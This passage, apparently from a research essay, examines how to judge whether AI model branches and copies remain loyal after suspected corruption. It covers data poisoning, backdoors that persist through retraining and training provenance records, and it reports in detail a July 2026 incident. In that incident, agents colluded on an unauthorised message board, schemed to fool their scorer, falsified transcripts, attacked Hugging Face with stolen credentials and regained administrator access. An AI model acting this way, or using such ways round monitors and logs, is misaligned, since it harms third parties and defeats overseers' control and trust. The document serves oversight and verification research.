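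These counts give a rough likelihood ratio. Each sample also contained two harmless conversations with the top rating, so a person has to read the flagged text to confirm that it is poisoned. If the reader always recognises poison and the monitor keeps flagging poisoned conversations at the rates observed, another sample of 100 from the most diluted mixture would contain no flagged poison about 37% of the time. A search that finds none then favours a clean branch by about 2.7 to 1. For the 12.5% mixture the ratio is about 170 to 1, compared with 1.02 to 1 for a passed honesty test in the earlier example. These figures rest on only nine flagged conversations, but investigators could also read far more than 100 conversations.

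The advantage disappears if the attacker hides the poison as well as Draganov and colleagues did. Their filters flagged poisoned and clean examples at similar rates, so a clean result would have a ratio close to 1. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that such methods might evade their monitor. The data's source then matters more than its content, because an examiner who can't detect the poison can still learn that a suspect model wrote the text.

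### A student with fresh weights and a corrupted teacher

Suppose a developer distrusts its whole model family and starts again from random weights, but saves money by training the new model on answers from an old one that may be corrupted. The training data's history would show that the new model descends from the old one, even though their weights would look unrelated.

That history should lower the prior, by an amount that depends on what the old answers contain. Open misconduct is dangerous to imitate but fairly easy to filter out. A slant in ordinary prose can survive filtering and pass between model families. *Phantom Transfer* found that even a conditional slant can do this. Its student models named Catholicism as their favourite religion more often when the question mentioned Reagan. Signals in meaningless data, such as numbers, seem to pass strongly only between closely related models,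 so the fresh weights give some protection against them.

All the students in these experiments had already been pretrained, and none learned everything it knew from a suspect teacher. Tang and colleagues did test students early in pretraining. After 2,000 of 143,000 steps, students picked up almost nothing from well-trained teachers that shaped their token probabilities, but by step 4,000 they could learn from these teachers. A new model might therefore be immune at first but lose that immunity while most of its training is still to come.

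For judging loyalty, the new model counts as a partial descendant of the old one. Its prior probability of being loyal should be higher than that of a branch that carries the corrupted weights, and lower than that of a model whose developer used no text from the old family. If the old model supplied only a few thousand answers about chemistry, the new model's prior may be only slightly lower than an unrelated model's.

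### A corrupted branch retrained to be loyal

A developer might instead keep the corrupted branch and train it to be loyal. The branch will then probably pass more tests, but investigators need to know whether the retraining removed the disloyalty or taught the branch to show it less often.

Suppose they think the retraining had a 0.3 chance of removing the corruption, a 0.4 chance of hiding it, and a 0.3 chance of leaving it in plain view. If the branch now passes every test, they can rule out the last possibility. The probability that it is clean is then 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4), or about 0.43. They can raise that figure only with evidence that removal was more likely relative to hiding than they assumed, which more tests of the same kind can't provide.

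The Llama replication suggests a way to collect evidence. The replicators reversed the pirate training, tried the trigger again, and found that the training had only suppressed the backdoor. Investigators who don't know the trigger of a real corruption can't do exactly that, but they could plant their own backdoor in a copy of the corrupted branch, apply the same retraining, and see whether the backdoor survives or returns. If it does, the branch's good behaviour is poor evidence that the original corruption has gone. If it doesn't, the original corruption may still be there, because robustness in the replication varied with the model, the way of planting the backdoor and the length of the original training.

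A retrained branch should therefore usually rank below a sibling that never received the corruption, even if the retrained branch behaves better. It can still rank above a corrupted branch that nobody has retrained. Training on a modest amount of harmless data can reduce emergent misalignment that a model doesn't hide, as the earlier experiment with 200 examples showed, so the chance of removing that sort of corruption could be well above 0.3.

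### Which differences should change the prior

A difference in fine-tuning justifies giving two branches different priors if investigators have reason to think it changed the chance of corruption, of learning loyalty, or of removal, and know in which direction. A split before the corruption meets this standard if the branch afterwards used no text, graders or code from the corrupted line. Training on separate data also meets it if the corruption came through the data. Training on a different subject isn't enough, so a legal branch and a medical branch that share a corrupted parent and a reward model should start with about the same prior, however different their responses sound.

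Some differences between branches affect the outcome but give no basis for assigning different priors. In the French experiment, three repetitions of the same procedure produced students that followed the hidden rule 15.0% to 38.8% of the time. The random seed evidently mattered, but nobody could have predicted which seed would produce the weaker rule. The choice of optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, doesn't justify different priors either. One optimizer seemed to make backdoors more durable in a single Llama model, which is too little evidence to rank branches by. Two branches that differ only in such ways should have equal priors, but they may have turned out differently, which is a reason to examine both.

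It is harder to judge how much the proportion of suspect text matters. Draganov and colleagues found that the effect of poisoning depended on the share of poisoned examples, with 2,000 in 5,000 working as well as 4,000 in 10,000. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in pretraining and found that the absolute number of poisoned examples mattered but their share did not. A branch whose data was 1% suspect text is therefore probably safer than one at 50% if the danger is a diffuse slant, but perhaps no safer if the danger is a planted trigger. Investigators who don't know which danger they face should start by assuming that the 1% branch is only modestly more likely to be safe.

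## Copies of one model running in separate contexts

In the first calculation, the isolated copy of the final model had a prior of only 0.08, because isolation could have protected it only from harmful messages. Such copies are plentiful and as capable as the model under suspicion, so it is important to know when isolation deserves more weight.

Copies with identical weights and settings can differ only through context and chance. The software normally picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns. The chosen token becomes part of the context and changes the probabilities of the tokens after it. Two copies that start the same task from the same instructions can therefore diverge at a single token and have very different contexts a day later.

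### Disposition and exposure

Isolating a copy of a model controls what enters its context but doesn't change its weights. If an instance with normal instructions and a normal task would be likely to betray its operators given an unobserved opportunity, the disloyalty is in the weights. Isolation might keep a copy of that model from finding an opportunity, but the copy would still be likely to take one. If instances are likely to betray their operators only after reading a certain message, a copy that never reads the message stays as loyal as it was.

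In most real cases, betrayal probably depends on both the weights and the context. A message might raise the probability of betrayal from 0.02 to 0.9 in one model and from 0.02 to 0.03 in another. The message causes the increase in both models, but the weights determine how large it is. Finding that a message led some copies to betray therefore doesn't rule out the weights as a cause, since they may make the model unusually susceptible to such messages.

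If few copies read a message that makes betrayal likely, most copies can still appear loyal. For example, if 5% of copies read a message that raises their probability of betraying someone from 0.02 to 0.9, and all copies have an opportunity to do so, only about 6% will. An observer who counted the rest as loyal would be relying mostly on copies that never read the message.

### The July 2026 incident

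The best-documented real case is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Two staff members of METR, an AI safety research organisation, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another such organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. They describe it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

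OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string as proof. The agents were supposed to be completely isolated from one another. An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, so many agents were unintentionally given an impossible task. These agents often looked for ways to cheat, and while doing so, some noticed that others were working in parallel.

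Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without solving the tasks, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Hundreds then worked together on ways to fool the scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

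Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. Participation had been about 20% until one agent confirmed a first success against Hugging Face's systems. The share across all 1,200 agents was lower, at about 58% (700 agents), presumably in part because some had finished before the attack started. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model.

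The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part in the attack. Another reportedly declined entirely after judging the activity malicious. A third refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting humans, but none that tried.

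The single reported refusal is only an example. If just over 90% of the 533 joined, up to about 50 stayed out, and nobody has explained why. Some may have objected, and others may have been busy with another project.

### What the agents brought to the board

It is hard to tell how much of this came from the weights and how much from the messages. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* reports that the board changed some agents' reasoning and made them more willing to take risks. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that OpenAI identified four patterns of misalignment behind the incident, one of which was agents adopting goals from one another. Agents also used credentials and techniques that others had posted on the board.

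But many agents wanted to cheat before they had read any messages, and that led them to the board. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents tag the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but didn't have time to check the tags carefully. Information about the scorer or access to it was tagged in 97 cases, a direct assignment or division of labour in 25, and a wish to help peers or the group in 21, with overlap allowed. So most joined without an order from another agent, and almost all were pursuing an aim they could have had alone.

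Events before July also suggest that agents' tendency to contact each other didn't depend on particular messages. OpenAI traces the first note between agents to 12 May, when an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed for its task and left a note asking others to upload it. Starting the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. An internal team saw some of this around 26 May, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand its significance in early July.

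On 6 July, after an outage, OpenAI replaced the service that the agents had been misusing, which erased their messages. It restarted its experiments on 7 July, and by the following afternoon new agents were communicating by another method. They had not read the old messages, so whatever led them to do this came from their weights, tasks and surroundings.

The weights are a plausible part of the explanation. OpenAI says it trained the internal model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other abilities, while the earlier board existed. One OpenAI researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that training in collaboration might explain why agents treated requests from strangers as instructions. But the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. A capable agent stuck on an impossible task might also think of asking its neighbours without such training.

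Comparing two models on the same board would help separate the explanations, because their exposure would be similar but their weights would differ. A search for agents that had used the main board found 1,074 instances of the internal model and 122 of GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol made up about 10% of the board's users. It made up only about 5% of the attackers. If both figures are right, roughly 30% of the Sol instances joined the attack, compared with about 60% of the internal model's. These rates are rough estimates, and the two groups may have differed in when they arrived and how long they could run. The difference is still a hint that the weights affected how agents responded to the board.

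OpenAI's response covered the weights as well as the board. By 23 July it had shut down all work using the internal model's family and locked away the weights, and it later found and shut down one more checkpoint. On 25 July it stopped training and running the model and models derived from it. These steps restricted many copies that had never seen the board, which was a sensible precaution even if the board was the main cause, because nobody could tell which unexposed copies would have behaved differently.

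### A clean record without an opportunity

The agents that never found the board have clean records because they had no chance to join the attack. An agent that would have joined and one that would have refused would both have this record, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the record is not evidence of which kind of agent it was. A better starting point is how copies with the same weights behaved when they did have the chance. Over 90% of those 533 copies joined.

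An agent that read the board for hours and did not take part is therefore a better candidate for loyalty than one that never saw it, even though the second had no contact with attackers.

The 90% figure shouldn't be applied to every unexposed agent, however. It describes agents that had mostly been looking for a way to cheat, found the board and stayed there. An agent with a solvable task may have had no reason to cheat or to care about the scorer. Suppose that 35% of the unexposed agents had impossible tasks and 90% of those would have joined, while 20% of the others would have. The overall rate would be:

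0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.2 ≈ 0.45

If only 5% of the agents with solvable tasks would have joined, the rate falls to about 0.35. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that many agents with clean records would have joined.

The 90% may also be too high even for agents with impossible tasks. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and 35% had impossible tasks, then no more than 1,200 of those 7,000 reached the board. The others may have run out of budget, cheated alone or admitted defeat. Some may have considered getting around the controls and decided against it. In that case, the agents on the board were the less scrupulous ones, and their rate of joining overstates how many of the others would have joined.

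The available data can't settle this, because the analysis covers only agents that reached the board. OpenAI searched the full set of transcripts for traces of contact with the board. Studying a random sample of the remaining agents, especially those that had the same impossible tasks as the attackers, would be more informative than studying the attackers further, because it would show how often agents stopped at the first barrier and what reasons they gave.

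The joining rate also depends on AI analysis. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to identify which agents had taken part in the attack. They checked samples by hand but found that their analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. An error of a few percentage points would hardly affect the argument here, but it would matter if the analysis systematically overlooked refusals. Whether the transcripts themselves are reliable is a separate problem.

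If the agent that declined was an instance of the internal model, as most of the agents were, it had the same weights as hundreds of attackers, and its refusal came from something in its context or from chance. A fresh copy of its weights, placed in the same situation as the others, would probably join about as often as they did. Preserving the refusal would require preserving the context too, which by then included the agent's conclusion that the activity was malicious. A lineage that lists only weights and training couldn't distinguish this agent from the attackers that shared its weights.

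### Drift without recruitment

An instance's behavior can also change without another agent trying to recruit it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compared the internal activity of several open models as they played many different characters. The characters differed mainly in how far they were from the model's usual helpful persona. In long simulated conversations, coding requests kept the models close to that persona. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, tended to draw them away from it, and models that had moved far away were more likely to give harmful answers. The experiment measured persona, not loyalty, but it shows that a copy that has spent a week talking to one user may behave differently from a new copy, even if neither has met another agent.

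Agents can also drift from their goals. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) reports on agents that received a goal in their instructions and then faced pressure to pursue competing ones. All the models drifted to some degree, but the best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

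*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) used the same kind of simulated stock-trading test with newer models. The models mostly kept to their goals under direct pressure. But when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, many drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. A model's good conduct from a clean start was therefore a poor predictor of its behavior after taking over another agent's work.

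Agents in the Hugging Face incident repeatedly took over one another's work. The agent that started the main board passed its notes on cheating to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent then sent out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to the newer agent. Unlike in the experiment, the newer agent may well have wanted to cheat anyway, but the notes gave it a project already under way.

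If drift comes from context, restarting a copy with an empty context should remove it. This works only if the copy is isolated from stored files and old messages, including its own, as well as from live contact with other agents. In the incident, technical resets sometimes returned agents to an earlier state but left their messages on the board, and one agent found messages there that it didn't remember sending. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running a different internal model with different post-training found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used it to regain administrator access.

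### Two copies, one exposed

Suppose two copies of a model start with the same weights, instructions and impossible task. One finds a message board and joins an attack, while the other never finds the board and reports that it couldn't do the task. It is unclear whether the second copy is loyal, because it may never have had the chance to join the attack.

There is a good case that the instance is loyal, because it told its operators the truth and nothing has happened to turn it against them. Almost any current model would probably misbehave in some cleverly constructed context, so if loyalty had to survive every possible context, almost no current instance would be loyal.

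The argument against calling the second copy loyal is that a copy with a dormant backdoor is disloyal even if it never meets the trigger. The second copy has the same weights as the one that joined the attack, and it is not obvious why missing a message should count in its favour when missing a trigger does not.

Two further facts help to decide such cases. The first is how likely the instance is to meet the context that would make it disloyal. It is unlikely to see a strange sequence of words that only an attacker would write unless there is an attacker, but messages from other agents are routine in an organisation that runs thousands of them. The second is whether the message deceives the instance. A loyal instance might do harm by mistake if it obeys a convincing forgery of its operator's orders. But if a message only offers help and company in something the instance recognises as forbidden,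 and the instance joins in, it was already willing to do that with the right partners.

The incident looks more like the second kind, although some agents may have mistaken other agents' requests for legitimate instructions. A copy that would stop being loyal after such ordinary contact should not be called loyal without qualification. The unexposed copy may be loyal as long as it stays away from other agents, and anyone who vouches for it should state that condition.

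The condition changes the numbers greatly. If the investigators in the first calculation became certain that the corruption had come through messages, they would know that the isolated copy had escaped it, and its prior would rise from 0.08 to 0.8. But if similar messages would corrupt nine in ten loyal copies, the probability that this copy is loyal and would stay loyal after contact is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08 again.

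Investigators could measure this directly by duplicating the isolated copy, with its weights and context, showing the duplicates a message board and counting how many join. The original would be unaffected, and the result would apply closely to it because the duplicates would differ from it only by chance. The main weakness is that the board might look staged, and the duplicates might behave well for that reason. Wijk and colleagues could not try anything like this on the internal model because they had no way to query it and OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

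Such a test would matter most if the organisation wanted the isolated copy to investigate the others, because it would have to read what they wrote and could be influenced by it. This happened in a mild form in OpenAI's investigation, where GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive when it submitted harmful code under an innocent description. The researchers did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they couldn't rule out that reading so many transcripts had made collusion more salient to it. An isolated copy given the same work would read the messages that isolation had kept from it. For that job, the prior probability that it is loyal should be closer to 0.08 than to 0.8, unless its duplicates had read the same material and stayed loyal.

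## Provenance records and who could have altered them

Almost every prior in the earlier examples relied on a record. The week 4 checkpoint was the best candidate only if the file dated from week 4. The prior for the sibling branch was justified only if the list of its training text was complete, and the prior for the isolated copy only if a log showed everything it had read. Investigators therefore need to know what each kind of record establishes and whether anyone they suspect could have changed it.

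### Hashes and signatures

Matching hashes show that two files are the same. If a developer computes a checkpoint's hash in week 4 and an investigator gets the same result in week 12, the weights are the ones the developer had in week 4. This supports the argument from date and takes very little work. Because a hash doesn't reveal the weights, the developer can publish it or give it to an outside auditor on the day it saves the file. If anyone later swapped the file, the hashes wouldn't match.

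A matching hash can confirm that a file is a particular checkpoint, but hashes can't show that a branch came from that checkpoint. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out that a hash no longer matches after any change to the weights, even a harmless one such as rounding them to save memory. The hash of a stored file also doesn't show which file a server loaded. To establish that, the server has to compute the hash as it loads the weights, and investigators have to trust the software that does this.

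A digital signature shows that someone with a particular secret key signed a particular statement. If a developer signs its checkpoints, a customer can tell them from an impostor's. But a system that automatically signs every finished model will also sign a corrupted one, and a signature made with a stolen key looks the same as the owner's. Key theft is a realistic risk if the suspects are capable agents. During the July incident, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the others.

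Anyone who checks a signature needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to the party named. That reason is the root of trust, and the agents in the July incident didn't have one. Some of them began signing their messages on 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 19 agents had posted public keys for checking their signatures and had sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. But each agent had introduced its own key under a name it had claimed, so a valid signature showed only that the message came from whoever had posted the key. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

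Wijk and colleagues could still trace nearly every message to its author because they had the agents' transcripts, which linked names to agents independently of the signing scheme. Similarly, if an instance signs the statement "I am the isolated copy" with a key it made itself, the signature is no evidence that the statement is true. For the signature to count as evidence, the operator would have to issue the key when it launches the instance and keep the key away from every other instance.

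### Logs and build records

A training log lists what staff or software reported about which code ran, on what data, with which settings and when. A signed build record is a similar report about a single file, signed by the system that produced it. Thakur and Khoury note that such documentation depends on an honest distributor. They also describe how people fine-tune, merge and republish openly available models under new names, often without documenting where they came from. Many of these models have no original signature to check.

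Developers can make a log hard to revise by including in each entry the hash of the entry before it. Changing an old entry then changes every later hash, so anyone with a copy of the latest hash can detect the revision. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logging, together with auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from. But these measures protect an entry only once it is in the log. If a script trains a model on one dataset and reports another, the log will preserve the false report.

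### Proofs that training happened as reported

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to check a trainer's record of how a model was trained. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings, signatures of the data, and a list of the data used at each step. A verifier loads one saved checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the results. Because chips introduce small numerical differences, the verifier accepts any result within a set distance of the saved checkpoint. To save money, the verifier repeats only some of the intervals.

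Jia and colleagues wanted to settle disputes over stolen models and to check training that a model's owner had outsourced to other people's machines. They argued that faking a proof of training would take at least as much work as honest training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who included several of the original researchers, reported in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that fakers could fool the method. They concluded that nobody could make it provably robust without a better understanding of how deep learning works.

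The method was also designed to stop a thief who wants to avoid the cost of training, whereas a disloyal system inside a developer would be spending the developer's computing budget and might not care about the cost. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a stricter standard, called proof of training data. The trainer has to convince the verifier that particular data produced the weights, and the protocol should withstand even a cheat who has more computing power than the original run used.

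Their protocol begins by deriving the random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset, so the trainer can't choose them. Changing one character of the data changes both. A dishonest trainer who could choose them might search for starting weights and an order that make a false dataset appear to lead to the finished model.

Next, the verifier tests what the model remembers. A model briefly overfits to text it has just seen, meaning that it predicts that text better than similar text it has not seen. For a piece of text d and a checkpoint W:

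memorisation(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

In experiments on GPT-2 (124 million parameters), average memorisation of each segment of data peaked at the checkpoint saved just after training on that segment. Invented checkpoints lacked this peak. Where a record joined two different runs, the checkpoints after the join showed no lasting memorisation of the segments before it. Checking 1% of the data took about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. The verifier can then repeat the training on any segment that looks suspicious.

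The protocol is weakest against undeclared extra data, because the verifier can't test the model's memory of text that nobody has disclosed. A large addition moves the weights unusually far, and repeating that segment of training exposes it. But a modest addition to a few segments can go undetected, and Choi and colleagues say they cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. Their protocol also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own scored attempts, because the data don't exist in advance. This is a serious gap for judging loyalty, since reward hacking arises in this kind of training.

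Repeating a random sample of steps leaves a similar opening. If a verifier repeats a share p of the steps, and k steps used undeclared data, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, the verifier catches a run with 300 bad steps about 95% of the time, one with ten bad steps about 10% of the time, and one with a single bad step 1% of the time. A single step can include many poisoned documents. Each step in the GPT-2 experiments processed 491,520 tokens, enough for 250 documents of nearly 2,000 tokens each. In the pretraining experiments described earlier, 250 documents planted a backdoor, although the researchers scattered them through the whole run.

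### Verifiable training in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work tries to handle numerical noise. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that the same computation can give different results on different hardware, or on the same hardware if the operations are scheduled differently, and that these differences can build up over a run. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c may differ slightly from a + (b + c), and chips group long sums in different ways. As long as honest repetitions of a run can differ, the verifier has to allow some tolerance, and a small alteration within that tolerance can go undetected.

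Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn removed the tolerance in *OPEN-1B* (2026) by fixing the order of every operation, so that all supported hardware gives exactly the same bits. This makes computation somewhat slower. They trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters this way and released its pretraining data, its code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on ordinary hardware, but replaying the whole run on one machine isn't feasible, so many auditors each certify a few steps. If they cover every step, they will detect even one altered step. Investigators would still have to choose the auditors carefully, since a suspect instance could volunteer to be one.

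In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) accept some uncertainty in exchange for speed. Their software keeps a signed, chained record of every update, with a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after it and a hash of the data. It also reruns a random sample of updates. For a model with about 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long with the software.

Liu and Sharma assume a malicious trainer that controls the scripts, data, memory and storage, much like a disloyal agent with broad access. But their practical version relies on a small, deliberately obscured program that runs alongside the trainer and signs the record, and they assume the trainer can't forge, copy or alter this program. That assumption is least safe when the trainer is an AI system good at breaking into software.

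A zero-knowledge proof would depend less on such assumptions. It lets a trainer prove that a computation followed the stated rules without revealing the data or the weights. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), proving training is much harder than proving the use of a finished model, because training is long, often involves randomness and is far more complex. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for 10 million parameters, about 1/200 the size of their own test model. Another option is a chip that isolates a computation and signs a statement about it. According to *OVIG* (2026), this approach is appealingly efficient but is an incomplete trust boundary, because AI workloads on such hardware can still be attacked.

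Even a perfect training record would not show whether the training had worked. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that training records could show whether a developer used reinforcement learning, or trained a model in a particular way to follow a written constitution. The paper predicts that it would be harder to verify which goals the training aimed at, since models may not have precisely defined goals.

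### Transcripts from the July incident

A transcript records what an instance read and did, and in the July case it also includes the instance's written reasoning. It is usually the only detailed record of an instance's context, so the claim that an isolated copy never received a harmful message depends on it.

Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%, contained falsified entries, in which the recorded action or result was not the real one. All the cases they found were obvious, small-scale tests. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the AI tool they used to search for them missed several cases they already knew about.

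More agents showed interest in falsifying their transcripts than succeeded. At least 20% showed clear interest, and looser criteria gave estimates of around 50%. In every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not humans. They also seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, so investigators could still compare it with the agents' recorded actions. Agents trying to mislead human investigators might alter their reasoning too.

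More skilful falsification would be harder to find. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtle or extensive cases and found none, but could not rule them out. They argue that the crude tests they saw are so far from tampering that erases its own traces that, if agents had attempted such tampering, some moderately severe cases should have turned up. This argument is reasonable for agents that were still learning and sharing their discoveries on a board, but it would be less reassuring for an agent that already knew how to erase its traces and worked alone.

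Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because of technical resets, and an unknown share ended early. To measure the gaps, Wijk and colleagues took 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the actions that produced them. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They could make this comparison because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. An agent that wanted to hide a message would have had to alter both.

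Gaps in the transcripts matter little to an account of what hundreds of attackers did together, but they weaken a claim that one instance never read a particular message, because the message could be in the missing part. Agents also communicated outside the main board, and the search that selected most of the transcripts looked only for traces of that board. Investigators need a copy's complete transcript or an independent record of its network traffic before they treat the copy as isolated.

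### Who could write to the record

In the July incident, the agents could reach some records more easily than others. Some agents realised that they could edit or delete logs stored in their own working environments, but correctly concluded that these were not the authoritative copy. OpenAI's own transcripts were harder to reach, and Wijk and colleagues saw no agent succeed in editing them afterwards.

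The message board was the record most exposed to alteration, because the agents wrote it on a system they were misusing. According to OpenAI, agents had administrator permissions on the machines that ran the board by 19 July, and OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try and fail to edit or delete messages, and thought it unlikely that anyone had materially changed the record. But they had no transcripts from the later break-in, so they couldn't check what those agents had done with their new access.

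A record is most useful if it was made before the suspected corruption and kept where the suspects had no access. A hash that an outside auditor received in week 4 is still useful even if agents take over the developer's entire network in week 12. A log on that network is reliable only up to the last copy stored out of their reach. The date the corruption began is usually uncertain, so the record has to predate the earliest plausible date.

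Investigators should also ask who could have gained write access with a stolen credential, and who else handled the record before it reached them. Wijk and colleagues had to request data from OpenAI because they could not retrieve it directly from the company's systems. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers noticed no sign of redaction. Their conclusions still depend partly on the company's word, though its motives for altering a record would differ from those of a disloyal agent.

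The software that writes a record could also have altered the model. Even if a build system's record names the right code and data and nobody has changed that record, the system itself could have added something to the model.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described this problem for ordinary software in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine code, which the computer runs. A compiler is also a program, and programmers usually compile each new version with an older one.

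Thompson imagined a compiler with two hidden behaviors. When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a backdoor. When it compiles a compiler, it adds both behaviors to the new one. Whoever planted them can then delete every trace from the source code, and anybody who compiles that clean source with the corrupted compiler still gets another corrupted compiler. A record stating that the clean source produced this program would be true, but it wouldn't show that the program is safe, because a corrupted tool could have built it.

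In Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario, researchers discover nine months after its release that a widely used coding agent was compromised. Every system updated in those months becomes suspect, and companies and the government have to rewrite years of infrastructure because they can't tell safe code from poisoned code. A trustworthy record of which tool wrote which code would at least let them identify what the agent had never touched.

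### Wheeler's reply

David A. Wheeler, a software security researcher, responded to Thompson in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral dissertation with a method he called diverse double-compiling. The investigator compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler of independent origin. The resulting program's machine code differs from the suspect's because the two compilers translate differently, but it should behave as the source code specifies. The investigator then uses this program to compile the same source code again. If the suspect was built faithfully from its source, the second result should match the suspect bit for bit. A match shows that the suspect contains only what its source code specifies, so people can once again check the compiler by reading its source.

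The second compiler only has to be free of corruption that would affect this particular translation, so it doesn't have to be trustworthy in general. The method also requires that compiling the same source code in the same way always gives exactly the same result.

For AI models, Wheeler's method works best for checking the software and chips that run the training. These correspond to the compiler, while the data and training code correspond to the source code. Because every replay of Open-1B should give the same bits, an auditor with a different kind of chip could detect a machine that had secretly changed an update. But the auditors use Gensyn's library of operations, so a corruption in that library could affect both the original run and the replay. For a fully independent check, someone else would need to write a second library from the same specification.

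The same approach could work for training code that an earlier model wrote. People can read the code, or they can have an unrelated model write its own version from the same specification and check whether both versions produce the same weights.

Replaying a training run is a poor check for corruption when an earlier model wrote some of the training data. The source code in Thompson's example was clean and only the compiler was corrupted, but here a corrupted model may have written part of the data itself. An exact replay would then reproduce the corruption, and a match would show only that the developer had trained on the data it reported. Reading the data may not help either, because the filters in the *Phantom Transfer* experiments could hardly tell slanted answers from clean ones.

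Investigators could ask an independent model to write new data for the same purpose and train a second model on it. The two models would differ even if both were clean, because they would have learned from different text, so a bit-for-bit comparison would not show whether either had been tampered with. Investigators could only compare how the models behave, and a disloyal model may behave well on purpose.

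Independent descent is also harder to find among models than among compilers. Developers use much of the same public text, and their models make many of the same mistakes. Sometimes the only model capable enough to investigate is related to the models under suspicion. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts from July, although other instances of it had joined the attack. A Wheeler-style check would have used a model from another developer, or at least compared that model's findings with Sol's.

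To know which tools are independent, investigators need a record of which models wrote each model's training data and code or graded its answers, and which models helped build those models. OpenAI said that the internal model behind most of the July attack was not intended for production. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether that model would have contributed to production models indirectly, for example by generating training data. If it did, a production model could have a matching hash, a valid signature and an accurate list of datasets, and still have learned from text the internal model wrote.

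## Ancestry read from the weights

Investigators who lack a trustworthy record of a model's ancestry can look for signs of descent in the model itself. Openly published models often lack such a record. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face name no parent, and the site does not verify the parents that the rest name.

Fine-tuning usually changes the parent's weights only a little, so a child resembles its parent in both its weights and its writing. But unrelated models resemble each other too. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported that a statistic computed from each layer's weights had a correlation of 0.927 between a Huawei model and an Alibaba model. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the figure for days, until someone compared it with the 0.3 to 0.7 typical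 of unrelated pairs.

### Agreement between outputs

Model provenance testing compares a suspected parent with unrelated models. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, begin with incomplete sentences of five to twenty words, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate". They avoid sentences with an obvious next word, because almost any model would supply it. They give each sentence to the model under test and to its suspected parent, and calculate

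agreement = prompts on which both give the same next token / all prompts

The researchers then repeat this with control models, which ideally do the same kind of work as the suspected parent but are not ancestors of the model under test. For each control, they test statistically whether the suspected parent's agreement is higher by more than chance would explain. With 3,000 prompts, 45% agreement with the suspected parent against 40% with the closest control would pass easily, but 41% against 40% would not. Since every extra control is another chance for a fluke, they require stronger evidence when they use more controls. They declare descent only if the suspected parent passes this test against every control.

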